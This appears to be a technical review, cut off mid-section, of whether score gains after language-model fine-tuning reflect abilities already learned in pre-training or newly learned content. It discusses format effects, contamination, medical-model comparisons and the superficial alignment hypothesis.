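# Do fine-tuning gains come from pre-training or from new content? Experiments and controls

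## What can make a score rise after fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of building one, developers run the model over a very large corpus (billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*). They repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give slightly more probability to the word that actually came next. The result is called a base model. It learns a good deal of grammar and geography without being taught either directly, because both help it predict the next word.

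Developers track this with the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual word, averaged over all the words. A word adds 0.69 to the total before averaging if the model gave it a probability of one half, 1.39 if a quarter, and zero if the model was certain of it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model that gave every actual word a probability of a quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

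Fine-tuning is any training after pre-training that changes the model's weights. Developers may train the model to predict further documents, such as a hospital's guidelines or a company's reports, just as in pre-training. They may train it on example answers, which raises the probability of a good answer given the question. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Documents and examples can contain facts that are new to the model, while a reward usually indicates only how good the model's own answer was.

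To check whether training worked, testers use held-out items, which they keep out of the training data. For example, OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its base models on one fixed held-out set of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. But pre-training loss describes only the base model. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The effect of fine-tuning therefore has to be measured another way, most often by comparing test scores before and after.

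Scores often rise after fine-tuning, and people disagree about why. One explanation is reuse, where the model uses what it already had more easily or more often. The other is uptake, where the gain depends on information that the fine-tuning data supplied and the base model lacked. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that pre-training has already produced, which would make most gains reuse.

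### Four sources of a gain

Some of the rise in a score can come from format learning, in which the model picks up the expected shape, style or length of an answer without answering any better. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compares a base model with its successor, which had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while the successor put the letter B in a marked box. Both were right, but a scoring program that reads only the box counted only the successor's answer. Over 500 multiple-choice science questions, that program reported a gain of 30.6 points. A program that reads the answer in either place found a gain of 9.8 points in the same outputs.

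Across four pairs of models with 7 billion weights each, Lyu estimated that format accounted for 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. On a pair with 32 billion weights and a different training recipe, the share was close to zero because the base model already put its answers in the box when asked. There is therefore no standard discount to apply. The 82% also does not carry over to published scores, because Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts.

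In elicitation, the answers themselves improve because training brings out an ability or fact that the model had but did not reliably show. The superficial alignment hypothesis, on which a base model already holds nearly all the knowledge an assistant needs, is a strong form of this idea. One way to look for elicitation is to hold the fine-tuning fixed and vary the pre-training. *How2Everything* (2026) reports such a test for writing step-by-step instructions, using checkpoints, or saved copies, from different points in one model's pre-training. The same reinforcement learning stage added 3.56 points to a copy that was a tenth of the way through pre-training and 20.33 points to the finished one. Since the fine-tuning data was the same, the extra gain of about 17 points must depend on something from pre-training. That could be latent skill at the task, but the experiment doesn't rule out that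 a model with more pre-training learns better from the same data.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, and a contaminated model can score higher by recalling them. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model whose fine-tuning data included three copies of six whole benchmarks scored an average of 10.8 points higher than a model trained on a clean set of similar size.

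Reworded copies of test items are harder to detect than exact ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model on copies of half the items in the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 points whether the copies were exact or reworded, and it rose just as much on the other half of the benchmark. Control texts that only resembled the items barely changed accuracy, so the topic alone was not enough. The gain on the other half can't be recall of those items. It looks more like a narrow skill specific to this benchmark, and it means that a random split of a benchmark does not give a properly held-out test.

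Uptake is what most people mean when they say that training taught a model something. For example, a company publishes its results after the base model's pre-training data ends, and the model trains on the report, then gives the right revenue figure. A test of uptake must ask about facts in the training text, using questions that don't appear there.

### Why two scores cannot separate them

Four sources can contribute, in any mixture, to the difference between the scores before and after fine-tuning, so the difference alone doesn't show how much came from each. This is true even when the first score is zero, because a latent ability and an absent one can give identical scores before training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* as part of their case for measuring the information gained in bits instead.

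Loss has the same problem. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) observe in *Beyond Perplexity* that frequent words and local regularities dominate the average, so a model can improve by mimicking a text's style while missing its facts. For example, suppose one word in a hypothetical 100-word passage carries a new fact. If the model raises that word's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the average loss falls by 0.06. If it learns only the style, and the loss on each word falls by 0.1, the average falls further, by 0.1.

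A base model that cannot answer a question before fine-tuning has often encoded the fact anyway. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the passage leading up to a fact, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it there. Then they asked ordinary questions, in two wordings and in both directions (where did the band first play, and which band first played there). Leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. When such models wrote out some reasoning first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, against 5–20% of those they had not encoded. Reasoning brings in no new information, so most of the recovered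 facts must already have been in the model. Wikipedia is probably a favourable case, since developers train on it heavily.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models, and trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced the right answer in 1,000 tries. The classifier was trained on other questions, so it could not have memorised these answers.

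A base model's failure to produce a fact is therefore weak evidence that it didn't learn the fact in pre-training. The evidence is much stronger when the fact could not have been in the corpus, because someone made it up or because it is too recent.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a base model correctly answers 40% of a set of questions about new company reports, and 62% after fine-tuning on those reports, a gain of 22 points. Testers then run two controls, which are comparisons that each change one thing to test one explanation for the gain.

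| Model | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 40% |
| Base model, better prompt | 50% |
| Copy trained on reports of the same style with different facts | 54% |
| Model trained on the actual reports | 62% |

The better prompt describes the form of answer wanted and gives a couple of worked examples. It changes no weights and contains none of the tested facts, so 10 of the 22 points were available without any training. The copy gained 14 points from the same kind of training on the same kind of text, with the answers left out. Together these gains come to 24 points, more than the full 22, so they must overlap. Training on the style presumably gave the copy some of the same help as the prompt. The copy is the closer comparison because it differs from the trained model only in the facts, which leaves 62 − 54 = 8 points as evidence of uptake.

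Both controls have made a difference in real studies. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely read reinforcement learning papers and found that most had understated the base model's score. With a standard prompt, sensible sampling settings and a scoring program that could read its answers, the base model beat the trained one in quite a few cases. Format can also hide a gain. In *OraclePhys* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on structural mechanics, two trained models at first scored below the untrained one. When the experimenters gave every model the same two worked examples, both deficits disappeared and the untrained model's score barely changed.

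The entire 8-point gain, from 54% to 62%, could be luck if the test has only 100 questions, because the standard error on the difference is then about 7 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. If any of the test questions also appeared in the reports, the gain would include recall of those questions.

The deeper problem with subtraction is that it assumes the final score is a starting level plus fixed amounts for style and facts. But learning an answer doesn't raise the score if the copy already gets that question right. Suppose the reports taught the model the answers to a random share of the questions, including some that the copy gets right through older knowledge or a good guess. The gain would then come only from the 46% of questions that the copy gets wrong. The 8-point gain found by subtraction is 17% of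 that 46%, so the model would have learned the answers to 17% of all the questions, about twice what subtraction shows.

Fine-tuning sometimes suppresses recall of older facts, which can cause an error in the opposite direction. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) traces most such failures to format or wordiness rather than plainly wrong answers. If these failures were more common in the copy than in the trained model, the 54% is too low and the 8 points too high.

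A gain can also require both style and facts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two models on the same plain statements about the capitals of made-up countries ("The capital of X is Y."). Before this, one model had seen other countries' capitals in five forms, including questions and commands, while the other had seen them only as statements. The researchers then asked both models for the new capitals with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither had met in training. The model with the varied practice got 97.7% right and the other got 0.0%.

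Practice with forms cannot by itself teach a model the capital of a made-up country, and the facts alone scored zero in this form. The 97.7-point gain came from combining them, so it is not the sum of two separate effects. The whole gain looks like uptake if a control removes the facts, and like format if it removes the practice. Neither reading is wrong, so a control needs a precise description of what it removed.

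### Three meanings of "learned"

How much a model appears to have learned also depends on the test questions. "The model learned it" can mean that the model can repeat the training text, answer a reworded question, or use the fact in a further inference. A model can score almost perfectly on the easier tests and still fail the harder ones.

Jang and colleagues' statement-only model completed its training sentences correctly 99.5% of the time. It could also complete "I know that the capital of X is", but its accuracy fell to 3.9% on "X's capital is" and to zero on the list entry. The list score stayed at zero after four times as much training on the statements, so weak learning of the facts does not alone explain the failure.

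*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) covers the third meaning. The experimenters fine-tuned six models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The base models had scored about 6% or less on a sample of these facts, so most were new to them. After fine-tuning, direct recall was 97% or higher, but accuracy was only between 5% and 18% on questions that required combining two facts. For example, a model might have learned that a certain protein is expressed in embryos, and separately that the drug mecasermin targets that protein. It was then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos.

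Accuracy was far higher, at 77–98%, on questions that asked which item two facts had in common, probably because the model had usually already memorised that item as the answer to a single question. Missing facts did not cause all of the chaining failures. When Dai and colleagues copied a model's internal representation of the starting item from one layer to another, which adds no information, chaining accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. They picked the layers where copying worked best, so these figures are an upper bound on what it can recover.

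## Specialist models: lower loss on field texts and higher medical exam scores

To build a model for a field such as medicine, developers often take a general base model and continue training it on texts from that field. The loss on held-out field texts falls, and developers often report higher scores on field exams. Both results can occur even if the model has learned no new facts.

### How loss can fall without new facts

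*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Chung and Kim, 2025) found that the 2,500 most frequent words made up about 75% of two large web corpora and accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss. Chung and Kim then enlarged the vocabulary, the set of words and word pieces a model works with, from 24,000 to 196,000 entries, and kept the data and computation the same. The average loss fell from 3.18 to 3.14, even though the loss on the rarest 20,000 words rose from 11.2 to 13.4. These were small models trained from scratch, so the experiment provides little evidence about fine-tuning itself. But loss is averaged the same way in fine-tuning, so a slight improvement on common words can outweigh a large deterioration on rare ones.

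The facts of a field are mostly in its rarer words, such as drug names and doses, so a model's perplexity on field texts can fall without the model predicting the facts any better. Suppose a medical passage has 1,000 words, of which 20 carry facts. Before fine-tuning, the model has an average loss of 2.0 on the 980 ordinary words and 6.0 on the 20 fact-bearing words, which means it gives each of those 20 a probability of about 1 in 400. The average loss over the passage is 2.08, a perplexity of 8.0. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how medical texts are phrased, which lowers the loss on the ordinary words to 1.3 but leaves the loss on the fact-bearing words at 6.0. The average loss falls to 1.39, and the perplexity halves to 4.0.

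*MedLLM* (2026) reports a similar real case in a model with 0.1 billion weights. Perplexity on medical text roughly halved over 1.26 billion tokens (words or word pieces) of further training. Accuracy on MedMCQA, a four-option medical exam on which guessing gives 25%, went from 26.5% to 26.7%. The average over three tests went from 29.9% to 30.0%. The paper concludes that the training taught the model medical language but not the facts the exams test.

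That may be right, but a model that scores this close to chance might be unable to use an exam question even if it has stored the relevant knowledge. Multiple-choice scores can also stop rising too early to be a good measure. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) cites the training logs of one open model, whose scores on 16 multiple-choice tests levelled off halfway through pre-training. Its scores on a benchmark built from a field's own texts kept improving for longer. The same paper tracked a 7-billion-weight model through further training on a series of fields and found perplexity unreliable as a measure of knowledge.

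Loss can also keep improving while the model forgets facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), factual accuracy during continued pre-training peaked and then declined, but the loss curve did not reflect the decline. The checkpoint with the lowest loss rarely had the most reliable knowledge, so a developer who picks checkpoints by loss will often choose one that has already forgotten some of the new material.

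### The Knowledge Retention Test

In January 2026, Zibakhsh and colleagues published the Knowledge Retention Test, a three-step test meant to track facts separately from style during fine-tuning.

1. A strong language model, the "teacher", splits the fine-tuning corpus into short passages that make sense on their own.
2. For each passage, the teacher writes several items. An item has an opening context and two possible continuations, one that the passage supports and one that is plausible but false. The teacher's instructions require the two to match in length, grammar and style.
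3. A program runs the model under test on the context followed by each continuation, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the words. The model passes the item if the true continuation has the higher sum.

One item is about the English town of Oldham, and its context gives 865 as the likely date of the name. The true continuation derives the town's name from the Old Norse name Aldehulme, and the false one from Aldenhume. The context indicates which article the item comes from without revealing the answer.

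In symbols, with *c* for the context, *x*⁺ for the true continuation and *x*⁻ for the false one, the model passes if

Σ log p(*x*ₜ⁺ | *c*, *x*⁺ before *t*) > Σ log p(*x*ₜ⁻ | *c*, *x*⁻ before *t*),

where both sums run from the first token to the length of the shorter continuation. Every extra token makes a sum more negative, so without this cut-off the shorter sentence would have an advantage. The price is that the last few tokens of the longer sentence don't count, and sometimes the fact may be there.

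Pairing each true sentence with a false one removes most of the effect of style. Suppose a model's log-probabilities sum to −30 for the true sentence and −29 for the false one, so it fails the item. After fine-tuning, it has learned how such articles are written, and the sums are −22 and −21. Its loss on the true sentence is much lower, but it still fails because learning the style raised both sums equally. To pass, it must learn something that raises the true sentence's sum above the false one's.

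Zibakhsh and colleagues checked the items using WikiText2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. When they gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, the source paragraph with each item, it chose the true sentence 99.56% of the time, so nearly all the items have one clear answer. Base models without the paragraph scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording alone seldom reveals the answer.

The test separates facts from style, but it can't distinguish learning new facts from reusing facts learned in pre-training. The base models had almost certainly seen Wikipedia, so a gain after fine-tuning on it could come from reinforcing facts they had already weakly learned.

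The main experiment compared low-rank adapters in two parts of a model. These adapters are small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. They were placed either in the attention layers, which move information between words, or in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. Both versions used Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, and had the same number of trainable weights and 5,000 steps of training on WikiText2. The feed-forward version consistently scored higher on the test, although their perplexities were indistinguishable. This fits earlier work that located factual associations in the feed-forward layers.

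Results from one small model are weak evidence for a general rule about adapters, and Zibakhsh and colleagues don't claim one. They also tested a model with 8 billion weights, but to study the effect of size. It started and finished with a higher score than the small model. The test also depends on how well the teacher writes the false sentences, since a carelessly written one could be easy to reject for reasons unrelated to the fact.

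### Recognising a fact and producing it

A model that assigns a higher probability to "Aldehulme" than to "Aldenhume" may still give a third name when asked where "Oldham" comes from. The test compares only two sentences, and many other wrong answers could be more probable than either. It also doesn't show whether the model can retrieve the fact when the question is worded differently.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured the gap between recognizing a fact and producing it. They made up 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures an invented disease, and wrote each in ten wordings. They then fine-tuned eight models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on these statements. At each pass through the data, they asked for the fact directly ("What is the cure?") and also asked whether a named candidate, either right or wrong, was correct.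 Neither kind of question appeared in training.

Recognition came before production in every model. For a period, a model could judge candidates well above chance but produce almost none of the answers. Production later caught up in most models, though one of the small models still had a gap at the end. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so nobody could have found the gap from the loss curve.

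When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, production collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. The loss on the original statements rose as production failed, but it did not indicate that recognition had survived. In another experiment, they replaced the answers with new ones. The models then produced the new answers but accepted both the old and new ones as correct.

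Large commercial models show a similar gap between recognition and recall on real facts that few texts mention. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues asked the models questions in words, whereas the Knowledge Retention Test compares probabilities, so the gap may be a different size on that test. A rising retention score is still best read as evidence that the model recognizes a fact, which may happen well before it can recall the fact to answer a question.

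### Medical models and their own base models

Most medical exams for language models are multiple-choice, so they also include the right answer among the options. Scores depend on the prompt too, and this mattered a great deal for early open medical models. Developers made these from general models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, mostly by training them further on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. They reported better exam results, but often compared their model with one of a different size or design, or used the same prompt for every model.

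Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, instead compared each medical model with the exact base model it came from, and optimized the prompts for both. For each model on each test, they tried 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of worked examples, and kept the one that scored best on a set of validation questions before running the test questions.

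To account for chance, they randomly redrew the test questions 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and used the resulting differences in accuracy to calculate a 95% confidence interval. The medical model won if the whole interval was above zero, lost if it was all below zero, and tied otherwise. With three worked examples in the prompt, the seven medical language models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

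An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), covered ten medical language models and added questions about real clinical notes. It also tested both models in a pair after further fine-tuning on a test's own training questions.

| Test and setting | Medical model wins | Ties | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
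| Exam questions, no worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam questions, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam questions, after further fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after further fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The prompt search had a large effect on the results. Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison with a prompt chosen only for the medical model, gave the base model the same prompt, and counted any higher score as a win. The medical models' win rate on exam questions without worked examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. Part of that increase comes from dropping the confidence intervals, which turns nearly every tie into a win or a loss.

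Changing only the prompt changed the results for Clinical Camel, a medical version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. With three examples and a separate prompt for each model, Clinical Camel beat Llama 2 on none of 11 exam tests and lost on 4. When both models used Clinical Camel's best prompt, it won on 6 and lost on none. Both counts take confidence intervals into account. On one of these tests, the two models' best formats differed mainly in punctuation. One put asterisks around the word "Question", and the other put hash signs before it.

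Many of the tests are short, so a tie is weak evidence that two models perform equally well. The anatomy test, for example, has 135 questions. If exactly one of two models is right on a fifth of the questions, the 95% interval for the difference in their scores extends about 7.5 points either way, so a real gain of 5 points would usually count as a tie. But short tests cannot explain why losses outnumbered wins by more than three to one.

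Some of those losses came from the format of the answers. The scoring program looked for an exact match, and some medical models rambled or refused to answer. When the experimenters forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, the medical models' loss rate on exam questions with no examples in the prompt fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and their win rate rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. Medical training had apparently damaged the way some models answered more than their knowledge. Even so, more than two-thirds of the comparisons were ties.

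Jeong and colleagues suggest that the general models may already have learned much of the medical material. Common pre-training corpora include PubMed articles, so the medical models were probably trained on some of the same texts again. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but it does show that a better prompt could remove most of the apparent advantage, even though the prompt contains none of the medical training data's content beyond a few worked examples.

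### The case for specialist training

Specialist training helped most on tests based on clinical notes. Without worked examples, Clinical Camel beat its base model on 7 of 8 such tests, Med42-v1, another medical model, did so on 6, and neither lost any. Their largest gains, around 20 points or more, were on tests that give the model a patient's full-length note and ask whether the patient has a condition such as asthma or diabetes, which is closer to a clinician's work than answering exam questions.

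But both models started from Llama-2-70B, which had no training in following instructions, and both trained on conversations as well as medical text, so some of the gain probably came from learning the format. Worked examples also help a base model with format. With three worked examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel won none of the note-based tests and lost two out of three, while Med42-v1 still won two out of three. This is a poor check on the largest gains, because the tests with full-length notes left no room for worked examples and had to be dropped.

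The comparison is cleaner after further fine-tuning. When both models in each pair had trained on an exam's own practice questions, the medical models won more than half the comparisons and lost none. Both models had learned the exam's format, so the earlier medical training must have left something useful that prompting alone had not brought out. The average gain was only 1.6 points, and gains tended to be less common in medical models built on the newer Llama 3. On clinical notes, nearly all comparisons were ties.

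Jeong and colleagues used adapters for this stage instead of training all the weights, which might have given a different result. They also tested only questions with fixed answers, so a medical model could be better at explaining a treatment to a patient without scoring higher.

Newer medical models do better in *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by a weighted average win rate. On the benchmarks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma scored higher than the general Gemma 3 both at 4 billion weights (0.378 against 0.321) and at 27 billion (0.502 against 0.461). Baichuan-M3, a much larger medical model, was slightly behind its base model on these benchmarks (0.598 against 0.603) but ahead on the open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516), which include the kind of task that the earlier comparison left out.

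Warner and colleagues noticed that medical models were more likely to ignore instructions about answer format, so they wrote a scoring program that accepts either the letter or the text of an answer. A medical model therefore would not lose points for giving one instead of the other. They used one prompt per benchmark for all models and did not search for the best prompt for each model. This avoids deliberately favouring the medical models, but a prompt could still suit one model in a pair better than the other.

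MedGemma's gain also cannot come from continued pre-training on medical text, because its developers did no continued pre-training on text, according to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026). The gain must come from other parts of its medical training.

*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff et al., 2026) provides the most useful recent control for continued pre-training. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7.3 million medical documents filtered from a large collection of German web pages. It trained another copy in the same way on an equal amount of randomly chosen German web text, less than 1% of it medical. The average score on four German medical tests was 59.1% for the original model, 61.7% after training on random text and 64.9% after training on medical text.

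Training on random German text therefore produced almost half of the 5.8-point gain, perhaps because the model became better at reading the questions. The remaining 3.2 points are evidence that the medical content mattered, but not strong evidence. The standard error on this difference is about 2.3 points if the two scores are treated as independent, and probably smaller because both copies answered the same questions. The advantage also varied between tests. Medical text was 5.9 points ahead on anatomy but 0.6 points behind on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions translated into German.

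Even if the 3.2-point gain is real, it could come from what the model learned in pre-training. The documents came from the public web, so the original model may already have been trained on them or on others with the same facts. Doll and colleagues also found that medical text helped a stronger model less. It added 6.6 points to a Mistral model with 7 billion weights that started at 49.7%, and 1.6 points to one with 24 billion that started at 71.9%, as one would expect if the larger model had already learned more of the material.

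## A thousand examples that turn a base model into an assistant

A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question by repeating it or by adding more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on example conversations, a step researchers call alignment. By early 2023, some datasets for this had millions of examples, and several companies had added reinforcement learning based on human ratings of the model's answers.

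In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 question-and-answer pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and picked 50 from an existing dataset. The questions covered many subjects, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared the trained model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through reinforcement learning. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

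From this, Zhou and colleagues argued for what they named the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", meaning which of the many kinds of text it can already write suits a conversation. They concluded that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment. If the hypothesis is right, nearly all the gain from alignment comes from reusing what the model learned in pretraining.

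Two smaller experiments in the same paper fit the hypothesis. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers did not improve. They also added 30 conversations to LIMA's training set, which had contained only single questions with single answers, and the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations can't have taught the model much of what those replies needed, so it must already have had most of the ability.

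Perplexity was a poor measure of answer quality here too. As training went on, the answers improved while perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange text got worse, so Zhou and colleagues selected checkpoints by hand.

LIMA's main weakness as evidence is that it measured success by which answers people preferred, and people may prefer an answer for its tone. The study did not test the model on questions with checkable answers. It also didn't compare the fine-tuned model with its base model given a good prompt, which would have shown how much of the gain required training.

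### Few weights, or none

Fine-tuning can also work when it changes very little of a model, which supports the hypothesis. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the low-rank adapters that Zibakhsh and colleagues used. Training 4.7 million weights added to GPT-3 worked about as well as training all 175 billion of its own. Accuracy was 73.4% against 73.8% on turning questions into database queries, and 91.7% against 89.5% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even smaller changes can be enough for some tasks. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta got 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task by training 200 numbers (*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2020). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues reached 91% on grade-school mathematics by training only 13 (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026).

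An adapter can be a tiny fraction of a huge model and still have room for many new facts. At 16 bits each, 4.7 million weights take up 9.4 megabytes, about as much as the text of a dozen novels. The adapter's small share of the model is therefore not good evidence that it learned nothing new from fine-tuning.

Prompting is better evidence, because it changes no weights. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful assistant and gives three example exchanges. They put it before every question and had OpenAI models rate the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, and the developer's fine-tuned version averaged 4.44. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the scores were 4.74 and 4.67. For the weaker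 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the base model with the prompt scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned version, 4.33 against 4.47.

The three examples were about renewable energy, a detective's interrogation and a friend who stole money. They contained hardly any of the facts needed to answer 1,000 varied test questions, so those facts must have come from pre-training.

Lin and colleagues also compared aligned models with their base models word by word. At each position in an aligned model's answer, they checked which word the base model would have put next, given the same preceding text. On average, the base model's first choice matched the aligned model's word at 77.7% of positions, and the aligned model's word was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The words on which the two models differed most were mainly matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

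These percentages probably make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model always had the aligned model's text to continue, so it never had to choose an approach by itself. The count also weights every word equally, although one digit can decide whether an answer is right. Lin and colleagues found that the open models they tested, including those with their prompt, were weak at mathematics and coding, and thought fine-tuning might still be necessary for those tasks.

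### Tasks where more training keeps helping

In April 2026, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* still described the hypothesis as a dominant view of training on example answers. Critics of the hypothesis mostly object that the supporting studies tested chat, where style matters a lot.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of a single task, such as mathematics, coding or questions that combine several facts. Scores kept rising with the number of examples, *D*, roughly in proportion to *D*^(1/*b*), where *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies the score by roughly the same factor, which would be about 1.15 if *b* were 5.

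They also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the GSM8K copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the same instructions as in the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%. This considerably weakens the argument based on LIMA's own preference results, at least for anything beyond chat.

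The GSM8K examples also taught a step-by-step format, so Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Format errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more. They concluded that pre-training does not supply all of a model's capabilities. That doesn't quite follow, because the base model may already be able to do each step, but unreliably, and may need thousands of examples to become reliable. Continued improvement rules out the claim that a few examples are always enough, but it is compatible with elicitation.

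Their other experiment is much better evidence of uptake. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the base model's pre-training data ended, and wrote a direct question and a follow-up for each. One direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and its follow-up was who that artist's father is. They trained models on the direct questions with their answers and held out only the follow-ups.

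| Model | Follow-ups correct before training on the events | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% |
| Copy already trained to answer multi-step questions | 27% | 55% |

The copy had learned the format beforehand, from data without recent events, so most of its 28-point gain probably comes from the new facts. A gain this large is unlikely to be luck, even with only 100 questions. But practice on multi-step questions had already raised the score on the direct questions from 8% to 32% before the model trained on any of the events. The model must have been able to guess some answers, or had already learned them despite the stated date.

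This contradicts the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues word it, that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pre-training. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and they were describing training on general conversations, not on a list of recent news.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accepts much of the hypothesis. He compares a base model to the chassis of a racing car, and says the best teams improve their cars far more during a season than by moving to a new chassis. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small model OLMoE from 35 to 48 almost entirely by changing the post-training. But he thinks it is wrong to call such changes superficial, because base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems start to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on many other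 reasoning tests.

Lambert also points to the growing scale of this training. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5% of the time used for pre-training. By 2026, single experimental runs could take up to 100,000 hours. He expects the elicitation view to remain correct only for lighter fine-tuning.

The amount of computation is weak evidence about where a gain comes from, though. A long training run can end in a small change that makes better use of what the model already had, just as someone who tries a million combinations on a lock ends up with only six digits. An equally long run can end in something new.

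### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's last step, the output layer, turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next word. The researchers trained only this layer of a Llama 2 base model to imitate the word probabilities of Llama 2's chat version. They counted whatever alignment this recovered as superficial, because the layers that relate words to one another had not changed.

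The new output layer removed all toxic and harmful answers on two safety tests, as full alignment had done. It recovered an average of 78% of the gain from full alignment on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, but only 58% on GSM8K. Among the models with 7 billion weights, for example, the base model solved 3.7% of the GSM8K problems, the version with the new output layer solved 14.0%, and the chat version solved 23.0%.

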